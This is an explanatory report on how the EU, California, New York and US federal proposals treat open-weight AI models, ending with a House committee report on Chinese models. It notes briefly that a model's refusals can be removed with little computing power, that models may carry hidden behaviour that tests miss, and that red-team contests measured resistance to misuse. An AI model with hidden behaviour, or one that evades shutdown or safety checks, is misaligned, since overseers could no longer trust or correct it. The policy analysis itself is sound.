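The EU AI Act requires the company that publishes a general-purpose model to meet duties such as documenting it. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which is presumed when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 advises developers of both open and closed models to adopt core safety measures before release. Özcan and colleagues note that the code emphasises safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to later users because open-weight models are hard to monitor once released.

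Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations. Almost every community fine-tune is far below it, so its maker doesn't take on a model provider's duties. A company that builds a fine-tune into a high-risk product, such as certain medical devices, can still have duties for that product.

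This threshold on computing power is easy to apply, but it is a poor guide to danger because removing a model's refusals requires little computing power.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and it has no exemption for open weights. Making a model available for others to modify or copy counts as deploying it, so the developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the weights. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The law doesn't cover someone who uses little computing power of their own to fine-tune a large model.

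New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, doesn't exempt open weights either. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it also applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, and requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, versus 15 days in California. Under both rules, incidents involving open-weight models are more likely to go unreported, because developers often can't see what people do with downloaded copies.

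Federal proposals tend not to cover open weights. Members of Congress introduced two relevant bills in the summer of 2026. According to thezvi, the FRONTIER Act would apply the approach of the California and New York laws nationally and permanently override the states. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to shut a model down, but only where it runs as a hosted service, since no one can shut down every downloaded copy.

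The White House's voluntary framework for testing new models exempted open weights too. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* criticised this exemption because open-weight models arguably pose the greatest risks. In August, the Center for AI Safety newsletter cited a WIRED report that officials planned to include open-weight models once they matched the best closed ones. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the government could enforce a ban on models that fail safety tests, because most people get models through sites such as Hugging Face or large cloud companies. Its author accepts that US law can't easily reach hosts abroad, and wants cooperation with China to deal with them. A ban would probably deter ordinary companies more than determined criminals, who can keep and share old copies.

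### The House committees' report on Chinese models

Much of the recent debate in Washington is about where open-weight models come from. In September, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) reported on legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. On 20 November, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, published a report that went further.

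The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, often in ways that are hard to track. It says companies choose these models for their price, flexibility and performance, and that the United States has no competitive alternative. The chairs also conclude that much of China's apparent progress relies on capabilities extracted from American models, that the Chinese state encourages open releases to make other countries dependent, and that ordinary tests may miss differences in how the models behave.

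They recommend building an American alternative, finding out which models are running, sharing information about threats, penalizing illicit extraction, and setting lasting rules with allies. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They compare the models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which was cheap to install but took years and billions of dollars to remove.

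The comparison with telephone equipment is only partly right. A company that runs Kimi on its own servers doesn't need Moonshot's permission to keep using it, and can often switch models more easily than a telephone company can replace its equipment. But it depends on Moonshot for improvements, because the largest recent gains in reliability came from developers' next models rather than outsiders' repairs. An American alternative would reduce that dependence if its developer kept releasing new versions.

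Finding out which models are running would help with safety whatever their origin, since a company can't fix or retest a model it doesn't know it has. A ban based on the developer's nationality is harder to justify by pointing to poor resistance to misuse, since the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro did well in Arena's test and a model from Nvidia, an American company, did worst in Gray Swan's November contest. Neither test covered the committees' main concerns, which are hidden behaviour and dependence on a foreign supplier.
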